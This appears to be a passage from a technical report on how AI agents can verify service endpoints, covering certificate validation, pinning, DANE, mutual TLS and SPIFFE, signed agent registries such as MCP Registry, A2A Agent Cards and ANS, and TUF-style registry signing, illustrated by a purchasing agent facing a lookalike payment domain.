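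An operator can easily check whether their own host application has the problem by pointing it at test servers with an expired certificate, a certificate for another name and a certificate from an unknown CA. It should reject all three. The test should include any tool that makes its own connections, since a local MCP server may use a different library and settings from the host application.

Even a correctly configured library usually checks less than a browser does. Python's standard TLS module, for example, does not look for Certificate Transparency timestamps, and it checks revocation only if the developer turns that on and supplies the revocation lists. An agent that uses this module benefits from Certificate Transparency logs only indirectly, when somebody else notices a false certificate and gets the CA to act. If the client ignores revocation, an attacker can use a stolen key for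 pay.example until the certificate expires, which could take up to 200 days under today's limit.

### The cryptographic warnings of late 2026

Every step above that involves a signature assumes that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. On 2 December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a separate NSA statement that describes a "significant threat", but this includes the threat from future quantum computers. Neither statement names a broken algorithm. Mozilla does not know the details, but understands that there has been a substantial advance, using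 ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. It assumes that well-resourced states might now be able to break such a system to attack valuable targets.

The browser makers' response centres on P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CAs that use P-256 keys. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, calculates that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a CA. Infobae reports that these include certificates at OpenAI and for Anthropic's API, so the change affects the addresses to which many agents send their entire context. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's view that the browser makers' plans don't indicate a practical break of P-256 today.

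If someone recovered a CA's private key, they could sign a certificate for pay.example, and the handshake would succeed. To prevent this, the client has to stop trusting the weak CA key; replacing pay.example's own certificate would not help. Chrome's new rule applies only to Chrome, so operators of agents will need to update the root certificates and libraries their host applications use. Otherwise, those applications may keep accepting forgeries that a browser would reject. Mozilla points out that Certificate Transparency would make such a forgery harder to hide from browsers, but many logs sign their timestamps with P-256 keys too.

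The same concern applies to signed registries and Agent Cards. ES256, a common signature format for JSON data, uses P-256, and no browser maker can force a registry's publisher to replace it. Publishers can move to larger conventional keys for now, and to post-quantum signatures, which should also resist quantum computers, when their users' software supports them. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards after examining Anthropic's recent results and urges organisations to speed up the transition. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found the new attack falls far short of breaking those standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA.

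No publicly trusted CA yet issues web certificates with post-quantum signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and a handshake contains several signatures. Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare favour Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the CA signs the root of a tree of many certificates and the server can send a short inclusion proof in place of most of the signatures. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare has applied to four root programs, the bodies that decide which CAs browsers and operating systems trust.

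### A valid certificate for a lookalike name

Better cryptography and stricter CAs cannot stop a forged invoice from sending the purchasing agent to pay-portal.example, because the forger controls that domain. A domain check from five continents would correctly confirm this. The forger can write a CAA record that permits the CA they choose, and can renew the certificate every 47 days. The certificate appears in the public logs, as it should.

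The owner of pay.example might still discover the fraud by searching the logs for new certificates with similar names. But the owner would have to think of the right variation, and then persuade a registrar or hosting company to take the site down. By then the agent might already have sent its token.

Some CAs offer extended-validation certificates, for which they check the company's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. This seems closer to what the employee wants to know, but company names are not unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and, without deceiving anyone about its name, obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payment company Stripe is a separate business, incorporated in Delaware. Ordinary HTTP libraries ignore the company name anyway and compare only the hostname.

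The host application can refuse the connection only if it already has a record that this company pays its suppliers through pay.example. The CA that issued the certificate for pay-portal.example had no way of knowing this and no reason to check.

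## When does pinning a certificate or key add protection?

A host application that has a record of pay.example can also store the certificate or key that the server should present, and close the connection if it gets a different one, which is called pinning. A pinned connection normally still has to pass the ordinary certificate check, so pinning only makes the client stricter. Its main purpose is to protect against CAs that issue a certificate to the wrong party.

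### What a client can pin

The narrowest pin covers the leaf certificate, which is pay.example's own certificate at the bottom of the chain. A client can instead pin that certificate's public key, and the pin still works after a renewal if the new certificate has the same key. A broader pin covers the key of the intermediate or root CA above the leaf. A company with its own private CA can also configure the client to accept only that CA for certain hostnames.

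Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, define a way to compute a public-key pin that Android apps still use. The client takes the part of the certificate that contains the public key and the name of its algorithm, in a fixed binary format called DER. It hashes this with SHA-256 and writes the 32-byte result as 44 characters of text:

pin = base64( SHA-256( algorithm and public key in DER format ) )

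Suppose pay.example's key is S, and its chain runs through an intermediate CA with key I to a root with key R. The company has stored two pins, one for S and one for a spare key, B, that pay.example keeps offline. During the handshake, the client computes the pins of S, I and R, finds S's pin on its list and continues. If an impostor presents a valid certificate for another key, nothing matches, and the client closes the connection before it sends the payment token. The client must ignore any certificate it didn't use to validate the chain. Otherwise an impostor could pass the pin check by attaching a copy of a pinned CA certificate, which is public, to an unrelated chain.

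Pinning a key takes little code. Okta (2019), a login software company, published a short piece of Python that hashes the key in the server's certificate and refuses to log in if the hash doesn't match one on the pinned list.

### Which attacks a pin stops

| What the client pins | False certificate from another CA | False certificate from the same CA | Stolen server key | What breaks the pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
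| Leaf certificate | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Every renewal |
| Server's public key | Refused | Refused | Accepted | A new server key |
| Public CA's key | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | A change of CA key |
| Private CA's root | Refused | Accepted, but outsiders can't normally get one | Accepted | A new private root |

The KLAYswap attackers had a genuine certificate from ZeroSSL, but it was for their own key. A client that had pinned Kakao's key would have refused it. A pin on Kakao's usual CA would have been weaker, because the attackers could choose which CA to deceive and might have succeeded with that one too. Pins have also exposed failures by CAs. Google built pins for its own sites into Chrome, and Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) credits them with helping to reveal the 2011 attack on the CA DigiNotar and a certificate that another CA, TURKTRUST, issued by mistake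 in 2012.

Pinning doesn't stop a thief who has stolen pay.example's private key, since that is the key the client expects. It can even keep the stolen key usable for longer. If pay.example makes a new key at each renewal, the stolen one becomes useless when its certificate expires. But if pay.example reuses its key to avoid breaking clients' pins, the thief can use the stolen key with each new certificate, since certificates are public. Breaking the key's algorithm mathematically would have the same effect as stealing the key.

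Pinning also doesn't help if the name is wrong. If an employee copies pay-portal.example from the forged invoice and pins its key, the agent will connect securely to the forger's server. If a coding agent can edit the settings file that holds the pin, an attacker who gets the agent to change the address can get it to change the pin too.

### Why browsers abandoned it

Google could pin its own sites in its own browser, but this did not scale to the whole web. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), which Evans and colleagues standardised, let any site set pins in its visitors' browsers. The site sent a header with a list of pins and how many seconds they should last. During that time, the browser refused any connection to the site whose certificate chain contained none of the pinned keys. With a few lines of configuration, a site could protect returning visitors from fraudulent certificates issued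 by almost any CA.

A site that lost its pinned keys could also lock out its visitors, because their browsers would refuse to connect until the pins expired. The site couldn't send a correction, since it would have to travel over the connection the browsers were refusing. Evans and colleagues therefore required every site to include a backup pin for a key not in its current certificate chain. They also suggested that browsers cap how long pins last at about 60 days.

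An attacker could use the same mechanism on purpose. Someone who briefly controlled a web server could install a certificate for their own key and send visitors a header that pinned it. After the owner recovered the server, those visitors' browsers would reject the owner's key, and the attacker could offer to sell the pinned one. Security researchers named this RansomPKP. In October 2017, Palmer knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case of hostile pinning, but pointed out in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* that it threatened even sites that had never used HPKP.

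Palmer, one of the HPKP standard's three authors, announced Chrome's plan to drop it. An August 2016 count had found HPKP on only 375 of the million most popular sites. Palmer's main explanation was that a site can't easily tell which keys are safe to pin, because browsers choose which roots to trust and CAs rearrange their intermediates without asking the site. Chrome removed HPKP in version 72 (Chrome for Developers, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*), and Firefox's developers announced the same step in November 2019 (Keeler, 2019, *intent to unship*).

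Much of this criticism does not apply to an agent whose operator writes the pins into the host application. No server can set those pins, so hostile pinning and ransom are no longer possible, and the operator can correct a mistake by editing a file. Certificate Transparency, which Palmer recommended instead, is also less useful to agents, because an alert from the logs comes too late to protect a token sent in the first request. Keeping the pins up to date is still difficult, because somebody else controls the keys.

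### Current advice

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, told developers in 2013 that "you should probably pin all the time", but has since reversed its position. In OWASP's current guide, *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, Gamache and Wall argue that pinning nearly always creates more risk than it removes, because browser makers now police CAs much more strictly. They would allow it only where one party controls both client and server and can keep them in sync. They also warn that pinned clients stop working where a company inspects its own encrypted traffic, because the inspection device presents its own certificate for every site.

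Google doesn't recommend pinning for Android apps either. It advises developers who pin anyway to include several backup pins, control at least one of the keys themselves, and set a short expiry date (Android Developers' *Security with network protocols*). After that date the app keeps connecting but stops checking pins. This prevents an old app from failing forever, but it may give attackers a way around the pins (Android Developers' *Network security configuration*). For an agent that can spend money, it is probably better to let the connection fail and alert someone.

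GitHub's code scanner still flags Android apps that don't pin certificates (CodeQL, *Android missing certificate pinning*), but companies that run servers for others mostly want their customers to stop pinning. Kozlov reports in *Avoiding downtime* that partway through July 2024, Cloudflare's customers had already had as many pinning outages that quarter as in the last three quarters of 2023 combined. When Cloudflare moved away from one CA, almost none of the affected customers knew they had a pin. These outages are real, though Cloudflare has an interest in discouraging pinning because it replaces its customers' certificates itself, and it caused part of the rise.

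API clients have the same problem. Zuplo runs gateways that sit in front of companies' APIs, and it replaces certificates without telling the gateway's owner. Zuplo's *Certificate Pinning* warns that a client with a pin can stop working at any time. If pay.example used such a gateway, its staff couldn't promise the purchasing agent that the key would stay the same.

### What happens when keys rotate

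From March 2029, a public certificate can last at most 47 days. Certbot, a popular program for renewing certificates, makes a new key pair at each renewal by default, according to the forum thread *A DANE-friendly Certbot workflow*. If pay.example used this default and renewed on the last possible day, a pin on its leaf certificate or current key would break about eight times a year (365 / 47 ≈ 7.8).

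In practice this would happen more often, because operators normally renew certificates before they expire. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum lifetime of 45 days by February 2028, and Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects servers to renew those certificates around day 30, or about 12 times a year. If the company needs two hours each time to notice the failure, confirm the new key with pay.example and update the pin, its agent can't pay anyone for about 24 hours a year. Staff would also get used to replacing the pin whenever a connection fails, and might do the same during an attack.

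According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), CAs must revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, so pay.example might have to replace a certificate overnight, without warning.

A stable key with a backup pin avoids most of this. Certbot can reuse the old key when it renews a certificate, so pay.example could keep key S for a year while renewing its certificates. The company's pin list would contain S and the backup key B from the beginning. At the end of the year, pay.example would switch to B, which the client already accepts, and create a new backup, C. The company would then have until the next switch to add C and remove S. If a thief took S before then, pay.example could switch to B at once and the company would remove S. Evans and colleagues advise getting a different CA to sign the backup key and rehearsing the switch. The backup key also needs careful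 storage, because a thief who had both the key and a certificate for it could impersonate the server to pinned clients.

Pinning a public CA's key used to be an easy compromise, but it has become less reliable. Kozlov notes that Let's Encrypt began spreading its certificates across ten intermediates in 2024, so a site can't predict which one will sign its next certificate. The Chrome Root Program, which decides which CAs Chrome trusts, is exploring requiring CAs to replace their intermediates more often. Chrome also plans to reject CAs with P-256 keys starting in March 2027, which will break some of these pins, probably including any on the CA behind Anthropic's API.

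With a private CA, the server can change its key every day without breaking anything, because the client checks only that the company's own CA signed the certificate. Lifetime limits on public certificates don't apply, and an attacker who hijacks a route can't trick a public CA into issuing a certificate the client would accept. Android's configuration file can restrict a private CA to named domains, and other clients should do the same so that a stolen CA key doesn't expose every connection. However, a private CA works only if the server presents a certificate from it. The company can arrange this for its own tool servers, but pay.example probably won't do it for one customer.

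### Learning the key on first use

A client without a built-in pin can accept whatever key it sees on the first connection, after the ordinary certificate check, and insist on the same key afterwards. This is called trust on first use, and HPKP worked this way. It gives no extra protection on the first connection, and an attacker who is present then can get their own key pinned. MITRE's *Certificate Pinning* describes both methods and gives built-in pins as the preferred one for mobile apps.

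Trust on first use suits a laptop that connects to the same few machines for years. Agents often run in containers that start from a clean image and are deleted after the task, so they treat every connection as the first unless the operator stores the pins elsewhere. An agent with stored pins will see the key change every month at many services, nearly always for legitimate reasons, and has no way to tell which changes are attacks.

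### Keys in signed DNS

DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) lets a domain's owner publish the pin in DNS, where clients can look it up each time. It relies on DNSSEC, in which each level of the DNS signs the keys of the level below, from the root down to pay.example. The pin goes into a TLSA record, which begins with three numbers. In a 3 1 1 record, the 3 means the record describes the server's own certificate, the first 1 means it covers only the public key, and the second 1 means the hash is SHA-256. A 3 0 1 record covers the whole certificate, so it has to change at every renewal even if the key stays the same. Before changing a key, the owner publishes the new hash next to the old one and waits until cached copies of the old record have expired.

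This solves the coordination problem because the same party changes the key and the pin. But DNSSEC is still uncommon among commercial domains, and the major browsers don't check DANE, which is used mainly between mail servers. Phillip Hallam-Baker, replying to Palmer in 2017, attributed DANE's failure on the web partly to administrators having to update records by hand, the delay from extra lookups, and network equipment that blocks unfamiliar record types. DANE also doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the domain's DNS account, or against a lookalike domain with correct records.

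*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for identifying agents, includes DANE as an optional check. It uses 3 0 1 records, which must change when a certificate is renewed, but lists no DNS change for renewals. This seems to be an oversight. The draft also has the client fall back to ordinary certificate checking whenever DNSSEC validation fails, so an attacker who can corrupt the DNS answer could disable the DANE check. The original DANE standard is stricter and requires the client to abort if the signatures are invalid.

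### Mutual TLS and SPIFFE

In mutual TLS, the client proves its identity as well as the server, by presenting a certificate and signing the handshake with its own private key. This limits the damage if the agent connects to a false server, though it doesn't help the agent recognise pay.example. The false server would receive the invoice and a signature that works only for that handshake, and could not use either to spend the company's money. SwissSign tells its customers that public web certificates will stop supporting client authentication in 2027, so the agent's certificate will usually have to come from a private CA.

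A company with hundreds of agents and tool servers can't manage all these certificates by hand. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for automating the work. Each program gets a name such as spiffe://company.example/payments. A helper process on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the program requesting a certificate, for example by its container or user account, and checks the result against the company's rules. If it matches, the program receives a certificate containing its SPIFFE name, often valid for only about an hour. Two programs then connect with mutual TLS, and each checks the other's name and the private CA's signature instead of a pinned key, so the keys can change constantly.

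SPIFFE works well inside one organisation. Two organisations can also use it together if they agree to exchange the public keys of their private CAs and accept each other's names. Most public APIs offer no such arrangement, and they can't add a SPIFFE name to their web certificates because, as Courtney and colleagues point out, the CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid names in that form in public server certificates.

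### Which agents should pin

The purchasing agent is a reasonable candidate for pinning because it sends a valuable token to one hostname, and a supplier can usually wait an hour for payment while someone investigates a failed connection. Before pinning, the company should get pay.example to commit to a stable key, a backup key and advance notice of changes. If pay.example refuses, the company could still set the host application to accept only a few CAs for that hostname, but it would have to update the list when pay.example switches to a CA that isn't on it. For tool servers that the company runs itself, a private CA is better than a list of pins. In every case, the company should store the pins where the model can't edit them, and no tool should let the agent retry a failed connection without them.

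Pinning doesn't suit an agent that finds its services while it works. An agent that has just discovered a currency-conversion API has no earlier key to compare with the one the server presents. Trusting the first key it sees doesn't help if the agent sends only one request. A pin from the directory where it found the address is useful only if someone the operator already trusts has signed the entry. Otherwise, an impostor could write the entry and include a pin that matches the false server.

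## How does a signed registry tie a service to its endpoint?

A signed registry is a directory whose signed entries link each service's name to its endpoint and keys. Before sending anything, the purchasing agent's host application could look up pay.example there instead of relying on an address copied into a settings file. How useful this lookup is depends mostly on who signed the entry and how the application got the signer's public key.

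### An entry for pay.example

The entry below is invented, but most of its fields have counterparts in real designs. S is pay.example's current key, and B is its backup key.

```
{
  "type": "endpoint-entry",
  "name": "example.pay/payments",
  "origins": ["https://pay.example"],
  "path": "/v1/",
  "keys": ["<pin of S>", "<pin of B>"],
  "version": 14,
  "expires": "2026-12-19T00:00:00Z",
  "signature": "<signature over all the other fields>"
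}
```

The company's settings contain only the stable name, example.pay/payments, which is the domain written backwards followed by a label for the service. The host application looks up that name in the registry and checks that the entry it receives contains the same name. The signature has to cover the name because the forger who owns pay-portal.example may also have a valid entry in the registry. Otherwise, an attacker on the network could answer a lookup for pay.example with the forger's entry, and the signature would still match.

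An origin is a protocol, hostname and port. The application sends the payment token only to an origin on the signed list, even if the model or a redirect supplies a different one. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted service's Agent Card and changes only the endpoint. The application can detect that change by checking the endpoint against the list. The path also matters if a hosting company runs several customers' servers under one hostname, because those servers can share an origin.

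The client compares the server's key with the pins in the keys field. This check protects against a false certificate, and against someone who buys pay.example after the registration lapses, because the new owner can get a valid certificate but has neither S nor B. The registry also makes pins easier to maintain, since the operator of pay.example can publish one new entry before changing a key instead of contacting every customer.

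The version number prevents rollback to an older entry. Suppose an attacker steals a key listed in version 13, and version 14 removes that key. The signature on version 13 is still valid, so the attacker could serve the old entry again. A client that has recorded version 14 will reject it. An agent in a fresh container has no such record, so its operator has to store the version number outside the container.

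An attacker can also keep serving version 14 after version 15 has come out, which is called a freeze attack. If the registry sets expiry dates two weeks ahead each time it renews its entries, the attack can last at most two weeks. A shorter period would be safer, but then a shorter outage at the registry would stop the company's payments. Expiry also removes abandoned services without anyone having to notice them.

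The signature stops a cache, a mirror or a network attacker from altering any of these fields. The type field guards against an attacker who takes something the same key signed for another purpose and presents it as a registry entry.

### The MCP Registry checks names but does not sign entries

The MCP Registry is the official central directory of public MCP servers. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, according to Model Context Protocol. In late November 2026, its maintainers still called it a preview and warned that they might reset its data.

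Publishers must prove they have a right to a name before using it. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account alice can publish under names that begin with io.github.alice/. For an organisation's names, Model Context Protocol now requires the publisher to be an owner of the organisation on GitHub, because ordinary members could otherwise overwrite the organisation's servers.

A domain owner can instead prove control of the domain to publish names under it. The owner generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a DNS record or in a file at a fixed path on the website. The owner's software then signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key. This lets the owner of pay.example publish names under example.pay/, while the forger can publish only under example.pay-portal/.

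If an entry refers to a software package, the registry also checks that the publisher controls it, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026). This improves on npm, where Li and Gao found that no rule reserved a product's name for its maker. Still, a developer has to know which name to look for. The name io.github.alice/pay-server shows which account published the server, but alice may have nothing to do with pay.example.

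The publisher's signature covers the timestamp used to log in. The documentation describes no signature over the entry that clients later download. HTTPS confirms that the entry came from the registry's server, but clients still have to trust the server and everyone who can edit its database. An intruder could change the endpoint for pay.example, and clients could not detect the change.

The working group that runs the Model Context Protocol registry also oversees a system of sub-registries, which redistribute its data. Without a signature from the publisher or the registry, a client that uses a sub-registry's copy can't tell whether the copy matches the original.

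Old keys are also a risk because the registry tries every valid MCP key it finds in a domain's DNS records. A former employee who kept a private key could probably still publish under the company's name until someone deletes the matching record.

### Signed Agent Cards

A2A has no standard registry, but a service can sign its own Agent Card, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes. The signer first removes the signatures field and certain fields that contain only default values. It then rewrites the card in the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which puts the fields in alphabetical order, standardizes number formats and removes unnecessary spaces.

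Next, the signer writes a short header. The header names the signature algorithm and the key, and it may include a web address, called jku, from which clients can download the public key. The signer encodes the header and the card as text, joins them with a dot and signs the result:

signature = Sign( private key, base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card) )

The client prepares the card it received in the same way, finds the public key and checks the signature.

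The specification lets the client take the public key either from its own store of trusted keys or from the jku address. The second option proves little by itself, because whoever wrote the card also wrote that address. A forger can write a card that claims to describe pay.example but lists pay-portal.example as the endpoint, sign it with a new key, and put the public key on their own server. The client downloads that key and finds that the signature is valid, which shows only that the card and the key came from the same person. Ghumare's sample code puts the key file on the same host as the agent, so an attacker who took over that host could replace both.

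A client can make jku more useful by accepting it only if it points to a domain that the operator has already linked to the service. A valid signature then shows that someone in control of that domain signed the card. HTTPS shows about as much when the client fetches a card directly from the domain, but the signature, as AG2 points out, still works after a client has stored the card or received it through a registry. For stronger evidence than control of the domain, the client needs the key in advance.

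Signing is optional in A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. An attacker could exploit a client that accepts unsigned cards by deleting the signature. AG2 therefore rejects every unsigned card once a developer turns on verification. It also requires a list of acceptable algorithms so that an attacker can't choose a weak one. A service can change keys without an outage by signing its card with both the old key and the new one, because clients that know either key will accept the card.

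The specification's sample card has no expiry date, and its version number describes the agent's software, not the card. A client therefore can't tell from such a card whether a newer one exists. An attacker could replay an old card until the client learns that the signing key has expired or that the publisher has revoked it.

### Why honest signatures can fail

JCS determines how to write the fields, but not which fields to include. A2A has its own rules for that. Required fields stay even if they are empty. An optional field stays if the publisher set it explicitly, even to its default value. Other fields with default values are left out. Suppose pay.example's card includes this fragment:

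```
{"name": "Pay", "description": "",
 "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []}, "skills": []}
```

Under those rules, the signer should sign this:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Pay","skills":[]}
```

The empty list of extensions disappears, while the empty list of skills remains because that field is required. A program that loads the card into its own data structures can easily lose the difference between a field set to false and a missing field. When it writes the card out again, it may add or drop a field, which changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches even though the card is genuine.

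In practice, one open-source verifier, written in Go, rejected cards that people had correctly signed with the official Python library, because it always wrote out an empty protocol version and an empty set of capabilities. The specification makes such mistakes more likely, because its step-by-step instructions tell signers to remove default values without repeating the exceptions. Differences between software versions add to the problem. Ghumare notes that the official JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification.

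Such a failure is hard to diagnose because AG2 gives the same message for an altered card, an unknown key and a disallowed algorithm. A developer can't tell from the message whether to suspect a bug or an attack. AG2 advises treating any failure as a hard stop. That is right for an agent that spends money, but if honest cards fail often enough, someone will probably turn the check off. Sending the exact signed bytes along with the signature would avoid most of the difficulty, though the card's contents would then be sent twice.

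### Self-signed documents and live challenges

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an identity document for agents that has its own expiry date and gives a validity period for each key. The agent signs the document with its own key. Prakash argues that this exposes tampering even if an attacker has compromised the domain that hosts the document. But the attacker could insert a new key and sign the document again, and only a client that already knew the old key would notice.

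AIP serves such clients better by using the public key itself as the agent's identifier. An operator who stores that identifier has also stored the key. The disadvantage is that the identifier must change whenever the key does.

Another protocol, Agent Identity and Discovery (AID), publishes the endpoint's key in the domain's DNS records. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, the client sends the endpoint a random value of at least 32 bytes, and the endpoint signs its reply. A valid signature shows that the live server holds the private key that matches the DNS record. An attacker can't pass by replaying a recorded reply, because the random value is different each time. But anyone who controls the domain's DNS can change the key, and the owner of a lookalike domain can pass the test with their own key.

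### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a third party that checks the service's claim to its domain and keeps a public record. Courtney and colleagues call this party a registration authority in their version 2 draft. Version 1.4.0 of the payment service would be named ans://v1.4.0.pay.example.

To register, pay.example submits its domain, its version number, at least one endpoint and a request for an identity certificate. The authority checks control of the domain with the same kind of challenge a CA uses. The service ends up with an ordinary web certificate for pay.example and a second certificate, from a private CA, that contains the full ANS name, including the version. The authority records the fingerprints (hashes) of both certificates in a transparency log, which uses the same kind of hash tree as the logs for web certificates. Finally, pay.example publishes several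 DNS records, one of which gives the address of its log entry.

Clients can then verify the service at three levels. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check. For Silver, the client also uses DANE to compare the server's certificate with a key or certificate hash in signed DNS. For Gold, it also checks the log's inclusion proof and compares the server's certificate with the fingerprint recorded in the log. The level describes which checks the client did, so two clients can reach different levels for the same service.

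Bronze adds nothing to what an HTTPS client should do anyway. Gold is much stronger, but the draft lets a client that can't reach the log fall back to the other two checks and record the downgrade. An attacker who can block the connection to the log can therefore remove the extra protection. An agent that makes payments should refuse to continue if it can't reach the log.

In the draft's opening example, which closely resembles the forged invoice, an attacker uses a lookalike domain to intercept a $50,000 payment to a supplier. Registration alone does not prevent this fraud, because the attacker controls the lookalike domain and can pass the authority's domain check. A client could then verify the attacker's server at the Gold level.

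Courtney and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company. The code is optional, and the agent would have to know the real supplier's code beforehand. The log would at least give investigators a permanent record of the attacker's registration.

ANS handles changes in domain ownership better. The authority repeats the domain check whenever a service renews its registration or releases a new version. A monitoring service also watches the registrar's data for a new owner. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. This matters because a registration can last for months. The sample record in the draft runs from 5 March to 5 October 2026.

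Every change to an agent's software requires a new version and a new registration. The registration shows which version the publisher declared, but not which version is running. Courtney and colleagues leave checking the running version to future work. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) promoted ANS as a way to verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged". GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* promises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does." These claims go well beyond the draft, in which the authority does not judge whether an agent behaves well.

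The Linux Foundation announced only that it intended to launch ANS, with statements of support from companies including Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce. The April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues was an individual submission that the IETF had not endorsed, and it expired on 15 October 2026.

GoDaddy, a large domain registrar, already runs an ANS registry. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, the registry accepts MCP servers, A2A agents and ordinary HTTP APIs, and a developer needs a GoDaddy API key to register one. If the domain is held at GoDaddy, the company checks the developer's customer account; otherwise, it uses a DNS challenge.

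A client still needs to know which log and which private CA to trust. The ANS software kit installs the CA's root certificate. The log's own server supplies its public keys, but a client fetching them for the first time has the same problem as with jku, since a false log would supply false keys. The log's address doesn't prove that the log is genuine either, because it comes from a DNS record that the service's owner controls. The operator therefore needs to get a list of accepted logs and their keys from another source.

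### Signatures from the operator

Approval has to come from the purchasing agent's own company, which can sign an entry itself. In *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026), the operator signs a card for each MCP server. The card contains the server's endpoint and publisher, a hash of its tools' formal definitions, and new descriptions of the tools. The client needs only the operator's public key, which the operator can install with the host application.

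Cartograph mainly helps an agent search through many tools. A malicious publisher can write a tool description that ranks highly for the wrong tasks, so the operator's language model writes a new description, and the search uses only that. Agyemang and colleagues argue that publishers therefore can't write text to win the ranking. This seems too strong, because the model may use the publisher's description as a hint and could repeat its false claims in different words.

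The test covered 22 servers with 374 tools, but it measured search quality and speed rather than resistance to malicious publishers. The right tool was among the first five results for 82% of 49 queries, compared with 59% for a keyword search. Every card in that test came from a fixed template, which gave all 29 tools on one server the same description. A separate comparison used descriptions of 119 tools that a model had rewritten. Signing all 22 cards took less than 50 milliseconds, so the cryptography is not an obstacle.

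Agyemang and colleagues say that their signature does not show that a tool is harmless. Their system also assumes a single operator, and sharing cards between organisations would require a way to distribute and revoke keys. The purchasing agent's company doesn't need to share cards this way. Its finance department could sign a short entry for pay.example, and the host application could require this signature in addition to any from a registry.

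| Design | Who signs | What a successful check shows | Where the client's key comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Nobody signs the entry | The registry's server supplied the entry | The ordinary web certificate system |
| A2A Agent Card | The service | The holder of a certain key signed the card | A trusted store, or an address in the card's signature |
| AID | The endpoint, for each challenge | The live server holds the key in the domain's DNS | DNS |
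| ANS version 2 | The registration authority and the log | Someone who controlled the domain registered this version and certificate | The client's software and its list of accepted logs |
| Cartograph | The operator | The operator signed this endpoint and these descriptions | The operator |

### If someone breaks into the registry

If a registry signs every entry with one key, that key is an obvious target for attackers. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if someone steals the key that signs the ANS log, every record in it becomes untrustworthy. Software update systems have the same problem, since users download signed files from a server that someone may break into. The Update Framework (TUF) is a widely used design for limiting the damage, and a registry of endpoints could adopt it with few changes.

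TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The root role signs a list of all four roles' keys. The targets role signs the content, here the registry entries. The snapshot role signs a list showing the current version of each file of entries. The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot and expires soon, perhaps after a day.

The more important roles can require several signatures. Suppose that five people each hold a root key and that any three must sign. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is:

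P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The real benefit is probably smaller because the thefts would not be independent. All five people might use the same brand of security device, or work in the same office. The registry can also lose two keys by accident and still sign.

To replace root keys, the registry publishes a new root list signed by enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones. A client that has been offline for a year can download each list it missed and check the signatures in order, so it never has to accept a new key merely because the registry's server supplied it.

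When the host application looks up pay.example, it downloads the timestamp statement and checks that it hasn't expired. It then downloads the snapshot identified in the statement, followed by the file containing the entry. The application rejects any version lower than one it has already accepted, which prevents rollback. The snapshot also stops an attacker from combining a new entry for one service with an old entry for another.

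An attacker who blocks updates can freeze the client's view of the registry only until the timestamp statement expires. The timestamp key signs so often that it usually has to stay on a connected server, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief with only that key could prolong the freeze until the snapshot or the entries expired, but could not write a new entry. The expiry checks require the client's clock to be roughly correct.

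TUF shows that an entry is the registry's latest, but the entry may still be out of date. If pay.example moves to another host and its operator doesn't tell the registry, the signed entry will still list the old host. ANS has monitoring services that compare a service's live DNS records and card with the log, and it aims to detect DNS changes within 24 hours. Before acting, the authority must have reports from more than one monitor and check the evidence itself. It can then suppress the service so that directories stop listing it. The authority can later lift the suppression, whereas revocation is permanent.

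Threshold signatures also don't help if the people who run the registry are dishonest or deceived, because they can sign a false entry together. A public log makes such an entry easier to discover, provided that someone else runs the log. Courtney and colleagues accept that a company that runs both the ANS authority and the log could forge records without any independent check. They propose publishing the log's root hash on a public ledger and letting different organisations run the authority and the log. GoDaddy currently runs both a registry and its log, and it also issues the web certificates unless the developer supplies one.

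### Gatekeepers, small operators and privacy

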